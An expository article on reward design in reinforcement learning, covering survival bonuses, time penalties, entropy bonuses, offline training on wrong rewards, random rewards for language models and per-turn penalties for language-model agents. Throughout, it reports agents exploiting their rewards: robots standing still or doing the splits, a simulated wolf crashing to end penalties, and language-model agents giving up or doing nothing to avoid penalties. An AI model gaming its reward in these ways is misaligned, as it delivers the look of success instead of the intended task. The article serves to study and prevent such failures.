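Sun and colleagues tested negative reward shifts on Mountain Car and four navigation tasks, with ten runs of each method. DQN learned better with a shift of −0.5 than without one. Adding random network distillation, which gives the agent extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states, made DQN worse. They attribute this to the extra reward being positive everywhere at first. When they also added a shift of −1 or −1.5, the combination did better than plain DQN.

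The b/(1 − γ) calculation assumes that episodes don't end early, but in these tasks reaching the goal ends the episode. A negative shift is therefore also a time penalty, which gives the agent a stronger incentive to finish quickly. The experiments don't separate this incentive from the shift's effect on exploration.

The same reasoning suggests that a survival bonus both penalises falling and encourages a value-learning agent to repeat the first way of staying up that it finds. This encouragement should fade as the agent's value estimates become accurate, but an agent that has stopped exploring may never correct them.

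Caution is more useful in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and so cannot correct an overestimate by trying the action. In Sun and colleagues' offline experiments, positive reward shifts improved results with both algorithms, and negative shifts made them worse.

### The entropy term as a payment per step

Some algorithms add their own reward at each step. Soft actor-critic (SAC) encourages exploration by adding α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how randomly it picks actions, to every reward. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) note in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* that this extra reward stops when the episode terminates. Positive entropy therefore works like a survival bonus. For continuous actions, such as torques, entropy can also be negative, and the term then works like a time penalty.

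The simplest test is a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end and loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode terminates. At first, it picks actions uniformly between −1 and 1, which gives an entropy of log 2, or about 0.7. With the entropy weight α set to 0.2, the entropy bonus is 0.14 per step, so the agent gains 0.09 per step instead of losing 0.05, and it does best by never reaching the right end.

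SAC with a fixed α made almost no progress on this task. SAC that adjusted α during training eventually succeeded every time, but it learned more slowly than versions without the problem. All the methods learned the best behaviour in another version of the chain, where the episode continued after the agent reached the right end, so the failure came from how the reward interacts with termination.

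The problem also occurred with a two-legged walking robot, which could earn a total reward of 300 for reaching a distant point and lost 100 if it fell. Yu and colleagues found that after 2 million training steps, a SAC agent was doing the splits. This position kept the robot from falling, so it collected the entropy bonus until the 1,600-step limit. The bonus had already shrunk by this point in training, but the agent had not yet unlearned the habit.

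Yu and colleagues propose two remedies. One subtracts a running average from the entropy bonus so that it averages zero. The other removes the bonus from the value estimates and uses entropy only when updating the policy. The second did consistently well on both the standard walking task and a harder one with obstacles. Milosevic and colleagues derive a version of SAC for their framework that includes a constant penalty per step, and show that dropping this penalty can change which policy is best, unlike in ordinary SAC.

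### Learning to survive from the wrong reward

Agents trained offline can perform well even when their reward contains no useful information. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues took standard datasets of recorded robot behaviour and replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents in total, using five algorithms.

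The table gives average scores for one of these algorithms, ATAC. On this scale, an agent that acts at random scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The imitation column gives scores for agents trained only to copy the recorded actions.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
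| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2D, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half Cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the first dataset, all three wrong rewards produced better agents than the true reward. These agents also stayed up for nearly the full 1,000 steps, compared with 808 for agents trained on the true reward and 457 in the recordings.

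Li and colleagues attribute this to the combination of algorithm and data. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions that lead to situations missing from the data, because they can't check what would happen there. An agent trained this way tries to stay in familiar situations as long as possible. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it receives, subject to staying within the data. With zero reward, only this constraint remains, and it works much like a survival bonus.

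Keeping an agent within the data produces good behaviour only if the agent must behave well to stay there. Hopper recordings stop when the robot falls, so longer recordings tend to be more successful. In the medium Hopper dataset, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length. Half Cheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, and the medium-expert dataset mixes better and worse behaviour, so an agent can stay within that dataset without running well.

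The medium-replay datasets come from many policies and contain more ways to survive. PSPI, another of the pessimistic algorithms, learned to stay up for all 1,000 steps on Hopper's medium-replay data with the negated reward, but it did not learn the task. It scored only 31, about what a Hopper would score for standing still throughout.

The agents still had some information about the task. For Hopper and Walker2D, Li and colleagues deleted the steps on which the robot fell before training on wrong rewards. Otherwise, an agent could have stayed within the data by falling. They also used scores based on the true reward to choose the degree of pessimism for each dataset and reward. The deletion doesn't explain ATAC's success on the first dataset, since agents trained on the true reward scored 88.1 with the deletion and 84.8 without it. But it lowered the score of CQL, a popular offline algorithm,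 from 85.0 to 46.3. CQL also failed almost completely with wrong rewards on most of the Walker2D datasets.

The effect also occurs in tasks with a goal. Li and colleagues recorded attempts at 15 robot-arm tasks, which ended when the arm reached the goal or after 500 steps if it failed. They treated the goal as a state where the agent could remain forever, so reaching it was the surest way to stay within the data. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with the negated one, compared with 58% for imitation. A good score on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that an agent learned from its reward. Li and colleagues recommend also training on wrong rewards as a control.

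### Random rewards for language models

A language model can also improve when its reward contains no information about its answers. Usually, the model answers mathematics problems and a program rewards the correct answers. The 2025 paper "Spurious Rewards" assigned rewards at random instead. These rewards aren't time-based, since the model doesn't earn more by writing for longer, but they show what an algorithm can do with a reward that doesn't distinguish between actions.

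According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, random rewards raised the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

The original explanation was clipping, a limit on how far the algorithm can change the probability of each token, or piece of text, in one round of updates. Random rewards should push probabilities up and down equally on average. But the limit is proportional to the current probability, so tokens that are already likely can gain more in absolute terms, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while one of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. On this account,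 training amplified the Qwen model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.

Later studies challenged this. One found that the model had probably seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a test it had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Another study calculated that the clipping effect is too small to explain the improvement, and also found gains in other strong models. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules.

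*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers a more general explanation, based on random-reward training of OLMo-2. If a prompt already leads a model to produce some useful behaviour, random updates can sometimes reinforce it. In one experiment, the problems were strings of random tokens, but the effect of training still depended on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

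## Choosing a survival bonus

A robot has little reason to stay upright if its survival bonus is too small, and little reason to move if the bonus is too large. Researchers ran into these problems with simulated walkers in experiments published in 2018 and 2020. The 2018 team removed the bonus during training, while the 2020 team concluded that it was necessary.

### Two experiments with opposite conclusions

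Reda and colleagues trained the two-legged Walker2D with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step. They used the TD3 algorithm and the PyBullet simulator, where the default bonus is 1, and trained ten agents with each setting. A larger bonus raises the score of any robot that stays up, so they tested all the agents on the reward without the bonus.

The default bonus of 1 did much better than a bonus of 0 or 5. Without a bonus, the robot learned to fall forwards, which earns some reward for forward speed before the episode ends. With a bonus of 5, it learned to balance and never took a step. Reda and colleagues concluded that the bonus is necessary because a basic walking gait is too hard to discover without it.

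Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) had used a much simpler algorithm in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. Their policies calculate each action as a weighted sum of the robot's observations. The algorithm picks a random change to the weights, then runs one episode with the change added and another with it subtracted. It repeats this with many random changes and moves the weights towards the versions that earned more reward.

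With the default bonuses for Hopper, Walker2D, Ant and Humanoid, this search found policies that stood still for 1,000 steps. Mania and colleagues therefore subtracted the bonus during training and used the default rewards only for the final scores. Their best Humanoid policies scored over 11,500 on average.

A Humanoid that stands still for a full episode scores just under 5,000, which makes some common score thresholds misleading. Standing still was a local optimum, because small changes to the policy lowered the score even though walking can score more than twice as much. The same is probably true of Reda and colleagues' robot, since with a bonus of 5, clumsy walking can earn less than standing even if skilled walking would earn more. A bonus can therefore leave the better finished policy with the higher score and still prevent the agent from learning it.

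### Why the results differ

Neither group tried the other's algorithm, so any explanation of their disagreement is partly guesswork. The size of the bonus accounts for some of the disagreement. Humanoid's default bonus is 5, and Reda and colleagues also found that a robot with a bonus of 5 stood still. Mania and colleagues removed the bonus instead of reducing it.

The algorithms also explore differently. During training, TD3 adds random noise to every action, so the robot is always moving a little and has to learn to balance anyway. Random search changes the policy's weights before an episode and adds no noise to the actions, so a robot that finds a stable pose can hold it. Mania and colleagues suggest that designers included the bonus to help train policies whose random actions keep the robot moving. But action noise doesn't always prevent a robot from learning to stand still, since TD3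 also learned to do so when the bonus was 5.

Random search also differs in comparing undiscounted total rewards over whole episodes. A Humanoid that falls at step 100 therefore loses 4,500 points of bonus, compared with a fall penalty of 500 at γ = 0.99. This pushed the search much more strongly away from policies that fall early, and Mania and colleagues argue that it needed to try such policies to discover walking.

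Without the bonus, in tests with 100 random seeds, the search succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% of the time on Walker2D, the robot for which Reda and colleagues found the bonus necessary. A small bonus might have helped there.

These results suggest starting with a small bonus for algorithms that add noise to each action, such as TD3 and PPO, and with no bonus for methods that compare whole episodes of a deterministic policy. However, the evidence is limited to two algorithms and a few simple robots.

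### Why position control makes standing easier

In the standard walking tasks, the policy sets the torque at each joint. In many robots, it instead sets a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller calculates the torque:

torque = k_p × (target angle − current angle) − k_d × joint speed

The constant k_p sets how strongly the controller pulls the joint towards its target, and k_d sets how strongly it damps the movement. Each joint behaves like a damped spring, so a policy can hold a pose by giving the same target angles on every step, whatever it observes. With torque control, a constant output would keep pushing the joints, so the policy has to learn to correct the robot's balance.

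Reda and colleagues found that agents with position control were more likely to get stuck standing still, because outputting constant targets is easy to learn and earns the survival bonus. The problem was worst for Walker2D. For that robot, they used a wider range of starting poses for the first 180,000 training steps, then returned to the usual one. For the other robots, they raised the standard deviation of the exploration noise from 0.1 to 0.2. Position control often sped up early learning but sometimes led to worse final scores than torque control.

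This problem is relevant to current robots because many use position control. In some systems, the policy outputs an offset from a default standing pose, so an untrained policy with outputs near zero already sets a target pose close to standing.

### A competition that rewarded standing

Standing still can also be close to the best policy under a badly weighted reward. luckeciano raised this concern in a GitHub discussion, *Is this reward function good for competition evaluation?*, about Learn to Move, a competition to train a simulated human body to walk along a map of target velocities. The agent earned an alive bonus and a reward for the duration of its footsteps, and it lost points for effort and for departing from the target velocity.

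In one test, luckeciano's agent took a single long footstep and earned 47 points, while losing only about 10 for effort and wrong velocity. luckeciano first thought that the target velocity at the starting position was zero, so an agent could stand there without a penalty. This was wrong, but the penalty for ignoring the target velocity was still small. luckeciano warned that the top entries might not walk at all and proposed changing the weights.

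If a policy can earn nearly all the available reward by standing still, the designer has to reduce the reward for standing or increase the reward for walking, because better exploration would not fix the problem.

### What counts as failure

The behavior that a survival bonus rewards depends on the rule for when the robot has failed. If the rule is too strict, the robot loses the bonus for harmless movements and cannot learn to recover from a stumble. If it is too loose, the robot can earn the bonus while kneeling or sitting.

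Designers sometimes copy a rule from one robot to another without adjusting it. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used a reward that gave the alive bonus only while the torso was at least 1.1 metres high. They then applied it to the Unitree G1, a humanoid whose torso is only 0.793 metres high when it stands. The G1 could never earn the bonus, and Fu and colleagues say that this effectively inverted the incentive to survive. Even after they corrected the threshold and searched over 38 settings, their method's improvement in smoothness on the G1 was not statistically significant.

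The rule should also fit the terrain. Lee, Wang and colleagues trained a G1 to cross raised platforms, beams and stakes (*Echo in the Steps*, 2026). An episode counts as a failure if the robot's torso touches something, its body tilts by more than 1 radian (about 57°), or its height falls below 0.9 metres. This minimum is greater than the robot's standing height, so the rule presumably measures height from a level below the platforms. Reaching the edge of the map or the 12-second limit counts as a truncation, so the robot has no reason to avoid either.

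### A bonus or a fall penalty

A designer can penalise falling instead of rewarding the robot for staying up. Current robot-training libraries support both. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* includes the functions `is_alive`, which returns 1 on every step without a failure, and `is_terminated`, which returns 1 when the robot fails. The designer multiplies the first by a positive weight or the second by a negative one. Neither function counts reaching the time limit as a failure. A third function penalises only the kinds of failure the designer selects, and a robot that triggers two of them on the same step receives twice the penalty.

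Since a bonus and the equivalent fall penalty rank all policies the same way, the choice between them is mostly practical. A penalty keeps its size when the designer changes γ, and it does not give an idle robot a high score. It also keeps the value of safe standing near zero, where a value network's estimates usually start. A bonus is more convenient for methods that require the total reward to be positive.

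The length of a time step affects how a survival bonus compares with a fall penalty. According to mjlab's *Rewards*, the library multiplies every reward term by the step's duration by default, so that a robot acting 50 times per second earns the same total as one acting 200 times per second. This scaling keeps the total bonus the same because the robot earns the bonus on every step, but it changes the size of a fall penalty, which the robot incurs once. A fall penalty with a weight of 100 subtracts 2 points at 50 steps per second and only 0.5 at 200.

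If the designer also adjusts γ so that the agent looks the same number of seconds ahead, a bonus with a weight of 1 is equivalent to a fall penalty of about 2 points at either speed. But the explicit penalty loses three quarters of its strength unless the designer multiplies its weight by 4.

A fall penalty can also easily be too weak to matter. *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, a guide for the robot-training library LeggedGym-Ex, gives typical weights of −1 to −10 for termination and 0.1 to 2 for following commands. The library multiplies all these weights by the step's duration, so at γ = 0.99 the penalties are equivalent to survival bonuses with weights of only 0.01 to 0.1.

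### Keeping the total reward above zero

A bonus also has to be large enough to offset the penalties, or the agent may benefit from ending the episode. In *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the survival reward has a weight of 1, and the rewards for copying a recorded human movement add up to at most 4.5. But the robot loses 10 for every joint outside its limits. With one joint out of range, even a robot that copied the movement perfectly would lose a net 4.5 per step, so if it couldn't move the joint back, it would be better off falling to end the episode.

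LeggedGym-Ex has an option that clips each step's total reward to zero when it is negative, which is an alternative to a large survival bonus. Suppose an untrained robot earns 0.2 per step for following commands and loses 0.6 for jerky movement. The total is −0.4, which at γ = 0.99 is equivalent to a reward of 40 for falling. With clipping, the total is 0 and the robot gains nothing by falling. Once the robot walks well enough to earn a positive total, clipping has no effect, while a bonus would still encourage caution.

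However, clipping hides improvements. If the robot halves its penalty for jerky movement, its total rises from −0.4 to −0.1, but the clipped reward remains 0. With a survival bonus of 0.5, the reward would rise from 0.1 to 0.4. Clipping would also erase most of a fall penalty, so the designer has to add that penalty after clipping. LeggedGym-Ex's code excludes the termination term from the sum it clips.

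Other parts of the reward can unintentionally act as a survival bonus. Fu and colleagues used a vision-language model to rate clips of a walking humanoid from 0 to 10. They smoothed the ratings and added the result to the reward on every step until the next rating, 200,000 steps later. A rating of 6 added 0.05 per step and a rating of 0 subtracted 0.25, whatever the humanoid was doing at the time.

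As Fu and colleagues point out, a term like this only changes the value of survival to the agent and can't reward a particular gait. At γ = 0.99, a constant rating of 6 is equivalent to a fall penalty of 5, and a constant rating of 0 is equivalent to a reward of 25 for falling. In an early trial with more weight on the ratings, the model gave scores near zero to a robot that was still falling over, and the robot learned to sit. In the full system, removing the ratings had no measurable effect.

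### Constraints as terminations

Losing future reward can also enforce other limits, such as a maximum torque. *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) gives each violation a probability δ of ending the agent's future reward. The algorithm multiplies the current reward by 1 − δ and reduces the weight of all later rewards by the same factor. The robot keeps running after a violation, so it can still learn to recover.

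The probability depends on the severity of the violation:

δ = p × (size of the violation ÷ largest recent violation)

The ratio is capped at 1, and p is the highest probability the constraint can produce. For hard constraints, such as keeping the robot's body off the ground, p is 1. For soft constraints, such as the torque limit, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. If the robot violates several constraints at once, the algorithm uses only the highest δ. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) explains that this lets a designer add constraints without adjusting the existing ones.

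If the agent's future reward is 100, a violation with a δ of 0.25 reduces it by 25. The same violation takes away more reward as the agent improves, just as a fall does under a survival bonus.

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method on Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraints. When they made every constraint hard, the robot learned nothing. They suggest that an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never receives useful feedback. With the mixture of hard and soft constraints, the robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time in simulation. An existing method exceeded it 8% of the time and earned less reward.

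The method requires rewards that are never negative, since otherwise the agent could avoid future losses by violating a constraint. A designer can meet this requirement by adding a constant to any reward that has a lower limit. The constant acts as a survival bonus, as it does in Milosevic and colleagues' framework, so it can change which policy is best. Chane-Sane and colleagues treat the requirement as a harmless assumption because it can be met this way.

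Chane-Sane and colleagues also found that a robot can become too cautious. In one version, the robot earned reward for following a commanded velocity. In another, following the command was a constraint, so moving at the wrong velocity put the robot's future reward at risk. On a real staircase that the robot had to climb sideways, the first version succeeded in 42.5% of attempts and often would not move. The second succeeded in 85%, but exceeded its torque limit 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the first. They suggest that the second version was more likely to explore unsafe behaviour to follow the command.

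Later papers apply the method to other robots. *LoComposition* (2026) uses constraints for a four-legged robot's operating limits but does not prescribe its gait. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), which is about legged robots for the Moon, notes that earlier studies had not examined how these terminations interact with the rest of the reward.

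### A parkour reward from 2026

*Echo in the Steps* (Lee et al., September 2026) keeps a large survival bonus but uses a separate penalty to discourage standing still. The robot earns 3 for being alive and up to 2 for matching its commanded velocity. When the commanded forward speed is above 0.3 metres per second, a term called "Don't Wait" subtracts 1.5 if the robot's forward speed is below 0.15 metres per second, another 1.5 if it is moving backwards, and a further 1.5 if it is moving backwards faster than 0.15 metres per second.

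The table shows the result for a commanded speed of 1 metre per second. It leaves out more than 20 smaller or more specialised terms, such as penalties for tilting and for sliding the feet.

| Behaviour | Alive | Velocity tracking | Don't Wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking forwards at 1 m/s | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Standing still | 3.00 | 0.04 | −1.50 | 1.54 |
| Moving backwards at 0.1 m/s | 3.00 | 0.02 | −3.00 | 0.02 |
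| Moving backwards at 0.2 m/s | 3.00 | 0.01 | −4.50 | −1.49 |

Without the Don't Wait term, standing still would earn 3.04, or 61% of the reward for walking. The term reduces this to 31%. The difference matters most early in training, when the robot often falls. Under the earlier condition, with the paper's γ of 0.99, walking beats standing still only if the probability of falling is below about 0.0065 per step without the term, or 0.023 with it. At 50 steps per second, the robot must therefore last at least 3 seconds on average before falling without the term, but only 0.9 seconds with it.

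Reducing the alive reward from 3 to about 0.8 would have the same effect on this comparison, but it would leave less reward to offset the many other penalties, so a struggling robot might get more reward by falling. The Don't Wait term reduces the reward for standing without reducing it for walking, and it doesn't penalise a robot that has been told to stand still.

Lee and colleagues add a termination rule for the same problem, under which a robot fails if it stays on the starting platform for more than 4 seconds. (The main text says 3 seconds, but the detailed list of thresholds says 4.) Because of discounting, the rule only modestly reduces the value of standing still from the start. Standing for 4 seconds is worth about 133 points, compared with 154 for standing forever. The rule also doesn't apply once the robot has left the platform, so only the Don't Wait term discourages it from stopping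 halfway across.

The trained robot crossed an average of 92.7% of the simulated courses across five kinds of terrain. The comparisons Lee and colleagues report test the robot's vision, memory and gait, so they do not show how much the Don't Wait term contributed to this success.

### How to set the bonus

These calculations and experiments suggest the following procedure:

1. **Check the failure rule.** Put the robot in its normal standing pose and confirm that it earns the bonus. Then try kneeling, sitting and lying down, and confirm that it loses the bonus in any pose that should count as a failure.
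2. **Find the lower limit.** Measure the average reward per step of an untrained agent without the bonus. If it is −0.6, a bonus below 0.6 leaves the agent better off ending the episode. Gymnasium's Ant does not meet this condition at first, because random actions cost it more than its bonus.
3. **Find the upper limit.** Take a robot that has just begun to walk and measure v, the extra reward it earns per step compared with standing still, and h, its fall probability. If standing never fails, walking beats standing only when standing earns less than v(1 − γ)/(γh) per step. For a robot that earns an extra 0.5 per step and falls every 200 steps on average, the limit at γ = 0.99 is about 1. Any other reward for standing, such as partial credit for following a command, counts towards this limit.
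4. **Choose a value between the limits.** If the lower limit is above the upper one, no constant bonus will work throughout training. The designer can reduce the penalties early in training, clip negative totals or add a penalty for standing still when the robot should be moving.
5. **Test other values.** Train several agents with no bonus, the chosen bonus and one about five times larger, and compare them on the reward without the bonus, as Reda and colleagues did.

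The limits are rough, because v and h change as the robot learns and a larger bonus makes it walk more carefully. The designer should recalculate the limits after changing γ, the length of a time step or the failure rule.

The most useful measurements during training are episode length, the robot's speed and the reward from each term. mjlab and LeggedGym-Ex both record each term's reward separately.

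| Sign | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes stay short and the robot dives forwards | Bonus too small | Raise the bonus |
| Episodes get shorter while the total reward rises | Penalties outweigh the bonus, so failing early pays | Reduce the penalties or raise the bonus |
| Episodes soon reach the time limit, but the robot barely moves | Bonus too large | Lower the bonus or penalise standing still |
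| The robot walks more slowly than commanded or refuses obstacles | Bonus probably somewhat too large | Lower the bonus or raise the reward for progress |
| The robot stands normally but earns no bonus, or earns it on the floor | Incorrect failure rule | Correct the thresholds |

Some of these signs have other possible causes. For example, a robot may stand still because moving uses too much energy or because it has stopped exploring. If it still doesn't move when retrained without the bonus, the bonus is probably not the main problem.

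## Choosing a time penalty

The usual time penalty is −1 per step until the agent reaches its goal. It suits tasks with a clear finish, such as moving a robot arm to a target, and agents trained on it sometimes perform better than those trained on a more detailed reward. But if an agent can end the episode without reaching the goal, it can learn to do so early to avoid further penalties.

### The case for −1 per step

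Without discounting, an agent that loses 1 point per step maximises its return by reaching the goal as soon as possible. The designer only needs a way to detect success. A guiding reward, such as one for being close to the goal, takes more knowledge of the task and can favour a poor route. For example, an arm that loses points for its distance from a target is discouraged from swinging wide around an obstacle. Like the time penalty, a single reward of 1 at the goal leaves the route open, but without discounting it gives the agent no reason to hurry.

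If the time penalty is the only reward, its size doesn't affect which policy is best, because doubling it doubles every return. The size matters once the designer adds a reward for success or a penalty for failure.

In both cases, discounting shrinks the penalty for later steps. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 per step can never total more than 100. A delay of 100 steps adds about 57 to the discounted penalty for an agent that would otherwise arrive in 10 steps, but only about 1 for an agent that would otherwise take 400, so long tasks need a γ closer to 1.

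### Three rewards for one reaching task

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, tested this argument on Reacher, the task in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. They compared three rewards:

| Reward | On each step | When the episode ends |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | After 1,000 steps |
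| Contact | 1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | When the tip is inside the target and almost still |

The contact reward is an occupancy reward, and the minimum-time reward is a time penalty. The researchers trained 30 agents with each reward, using SAC with the same settings. They tested every agent on 500 episodes of 5,000 steps.

Agents with the guiding reward learned fastest. Those with the time penalty learned most slowly, and their progress varied most between runs. Once trained, however, the time-penalty agents took about a third as long to reach the target on the easy version of the task and about half as long on the hard version, which has a smaller target. They also stayed inside the target for over 500 more steps. Even when scored on the guiding reward, they matched the agents trained on it in the easy version and beat them in the hard one.

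The advantage over the contact reward is surprising because the two rewards should favour the same behaviour. If an agent arrives after T steps and stays in the target, then at γ = 0.99 its discounted contact reward is proportional to γ^T and its discounted time penalties add up to 100γ^T − 100. Both increase with γ^T, so they rank such agents in the same order.

The difference must come from how the agents learned or from the rule for ending the episode. Only the time-penalty task required the arm to come almost to rest, and agents trained on the other rewards often couldn't slow down enough to complete it. That requirement may explain why the time-penalty agents stayed on target for longer. Another possible cause is that negative rewards encourage exploration, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments with shifted rewards. The comparison doesn't separate these causes.

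### What happens when time runs out

In these experiments, only reaching the target ends a time-penalty episode. If the arm runs out of time, it moves to a new starting position, but the target stays where it was and the penalties keep adding up. Vasan and colleagues also charge for the reset, since resetting a real robot takes time. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset charge of 20, an agent that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has this return:

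3 × (−100 − 20) − 25 = −385

The episode continues after a timeout, so the agent loses another 20 points for the reset and still has to reach the same target. If the timeout ended the episode instead, the first failed attempt would have a return of −100 and the agent would lose nothing more. The reset penalty also gives an agent in a bad position less reason to wait for a fresh start. The learning algorithm has to treat the timeout as a truncation.

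This accounting also makes scores comparable across time limits. In Mountain Car, by contrast, an agent that never reaches the flag scores −200, and halving the time limit would raise that to −100. When timeouts don't end the episode, the designer can change the limit to improve training without changing the task.

### Checking whether an untrained agent ever succeeds

An agent that never reaches the goal loses 1 point per step whatever it does, so it can't learn from the reward which actions help. Vasan and colleagues therefore counted how often an untrained policy, which acts at random, reached the goal in 20,000 steps. In simulation, agents learned better in setups where the untrained policy reached the goal more often.

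The time limit affects this number. A longer limit gives the agent more time to reach the goal by chance, but it can also leave the agent stuck in a position where random actions achieve nothing.

The researchers concluded that about 10 hits in 20,000 steps should be enough. At that rate, a buffer of 100,000 steps contains about 50 successes, and roughly one in eight training batches of 256 steps includes one. They then chose time limits to pass this threshold on four real robots, which learned from camera images:

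| Robot and task | Time limit | Hits in 20,000 steps | Training steps | Robot time, without resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm: move a camera close to a bean bag | 3, 6 or 30 s | 12.6, 13.0 or 7.8 | 60,000 | 40 minutes |
| UR5 arm: move its fingertip to a red target on a screen | 6 s | 14.4 | 100,000 | 1.1 hours |
| Create, a wheeled robot: drive to a green sticky note | 15 s | 18.8 | 100,000 | 1.25 hours |
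| Vector, a small wheeled robot: find its charger | 30 s | 11.0 | 160,000 | 4.4 hours |

(The paper gives 1.1 hours for the Franka arm, but 60,000 steps at 25 per second take 40 minutes.)

All four robots learned their tasks, with five training runs each, so a random policy with a little over 10 hits can be a good enough start. The results don't show whether training would fail with fewer hits, because the researchers selected setups they expected to work.

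The advantage over guiding rewards was also smaller on real robots. For the two arms, Vasan and colleagues compared the time penalty with a reward for keeping the target large and central in the camera image. The time-penalty agents were only slightly faster, although they again stayed on target longer.

A 2026 experiment found no advantage in final performance. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to rotate a crystal until its X-ray pattern showed that it was aligned to within 5 degrees. One version had a penalty of 1 per step and a reward of 100 for success. The other had the same final reward, plus a reward on each step for reducing the angle to the target:

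reward = 100 × (previous angle − new angle) ÷ (starting angle × √step number)

The time penalty slowed learning, but both versions ended up equally good. The guiding reward here already favours speed, because the same progress earns less on later steps. It also rewards progress, whereas Reacher's depends on distance. A time penalty is probably most useful when the designer doesn't know how to write a good guiding reward.

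### The wolf that ran into a rock

In all these tasks, the agent could stop the penalties only by succeeding. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes a game in which the agent could also stop them by dying. A simulated wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 0.1 points for every second and lost 1 point for running into a rock, which killed it.

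After 20,000 training iterations, the wolf had become worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into the rock. The story spread widely on Chinese social media, where many people compared the wolf to burnt-out workers.

The point values explain the wolf's behaviour. Assume that a chase lasts 20 seconds and has a probability p of ending in a catch. The chase costs 2 points in time penalties, so its expected return is 10p − 2. Crashing at once has a return of −1. Chasing is therefore better only if:

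10p − 2 > −1, or p > 0.1

For a 20-second chase, a wolf does better by crashing if its chance of catching a sheep is below 10%. This threshold rises to 20% for a 30-second chase and 50% for a 60-second one. If a chase takes less than 10 seconds, the wolf should attempt it even with no chance of success.

One of the designers, known as Sdust, said the main problem was too little training. The team trained the wolf for longer, and it learned to catch sheep. The calculation supports part of this explanation. A wolf that succeeds in half its chases has an expected return of 3, so a skilled wolf should hunt.

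But too little training doesn't explain why the wolf got worse. While its success rate is below 10%, training makes it more likely to crash into the rock, and if it crashes right away, it gets no practice at hunting. More training helps only if the wolf still explores enough to catch some sheep by chance. This presumably happened here, but a designer can't rely on it.

Changing the reward would have been more reliable. With a crash penalty of more than 2, even a hopeless 20-second chase is better than crashing. Reducing the time penalty to less than 0.05 per second has the same effect. Raising the reward for a catch from 10 to 100 would lower the threshold to 1%, but it wouldn't help a wolf that never catches anything. (A reward learned from examples can create the same incentive if it is always negative, as the next section describes.)

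### Charging language-model agents for their time

A language-model agent works in turns until it gives a final answer. On each turn, it writes text and can call a tool, such as a web search. Designers often penalize turns, tool calls or tokens to save time and money. Srinivasan's *Learning When to Use Tools* describes how, without a penalty, an agent calls tools more than it needs to, but if the penalty is too high, it avoids them even when they would help. Penalties for long written reasoning are similar, and *AdaptThink* (2025) includes a method with such a penalty among those it compares against.

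These agents can always end the episode by answering. An early answer can succeed, unlike the wolf's crash, because the agent may guess correctly. A penalty can therefore make an agent more efficient, but it can also lead it to guess or give up. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found examples of all three.

Many of these agents learn with GRPO, an algorithm that makes several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. A per-turn penalty favours the quickest success when every attempt succeeds, but when every attempt fails, the rewards differ only in the penalty, so training favours the attempt in which the agent gave up first. Some versions of GRPO also divide each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so when every attempt fails, a tiny penalty has as much influence as a large one.

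In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) penalised agents for breaking rules, such as acting before completing a required check. With the penalties alone, the agents' success rate fell to zero in every run. Li and Shi call this an inaction trap, because the agents could avoid penalties by doing nothing. Vasan and colleagues' robots also learned only from penalties, but they were penalised even when they did nothing.

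A reward for success changed the outcome. On a set of command-line tasks, Li and Shi's agents broke 0.66 rules per episode with both the reward and the penalties, compared with 3.71 with the reward alone. They also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, but succeeded about 10% of the time in both cases.

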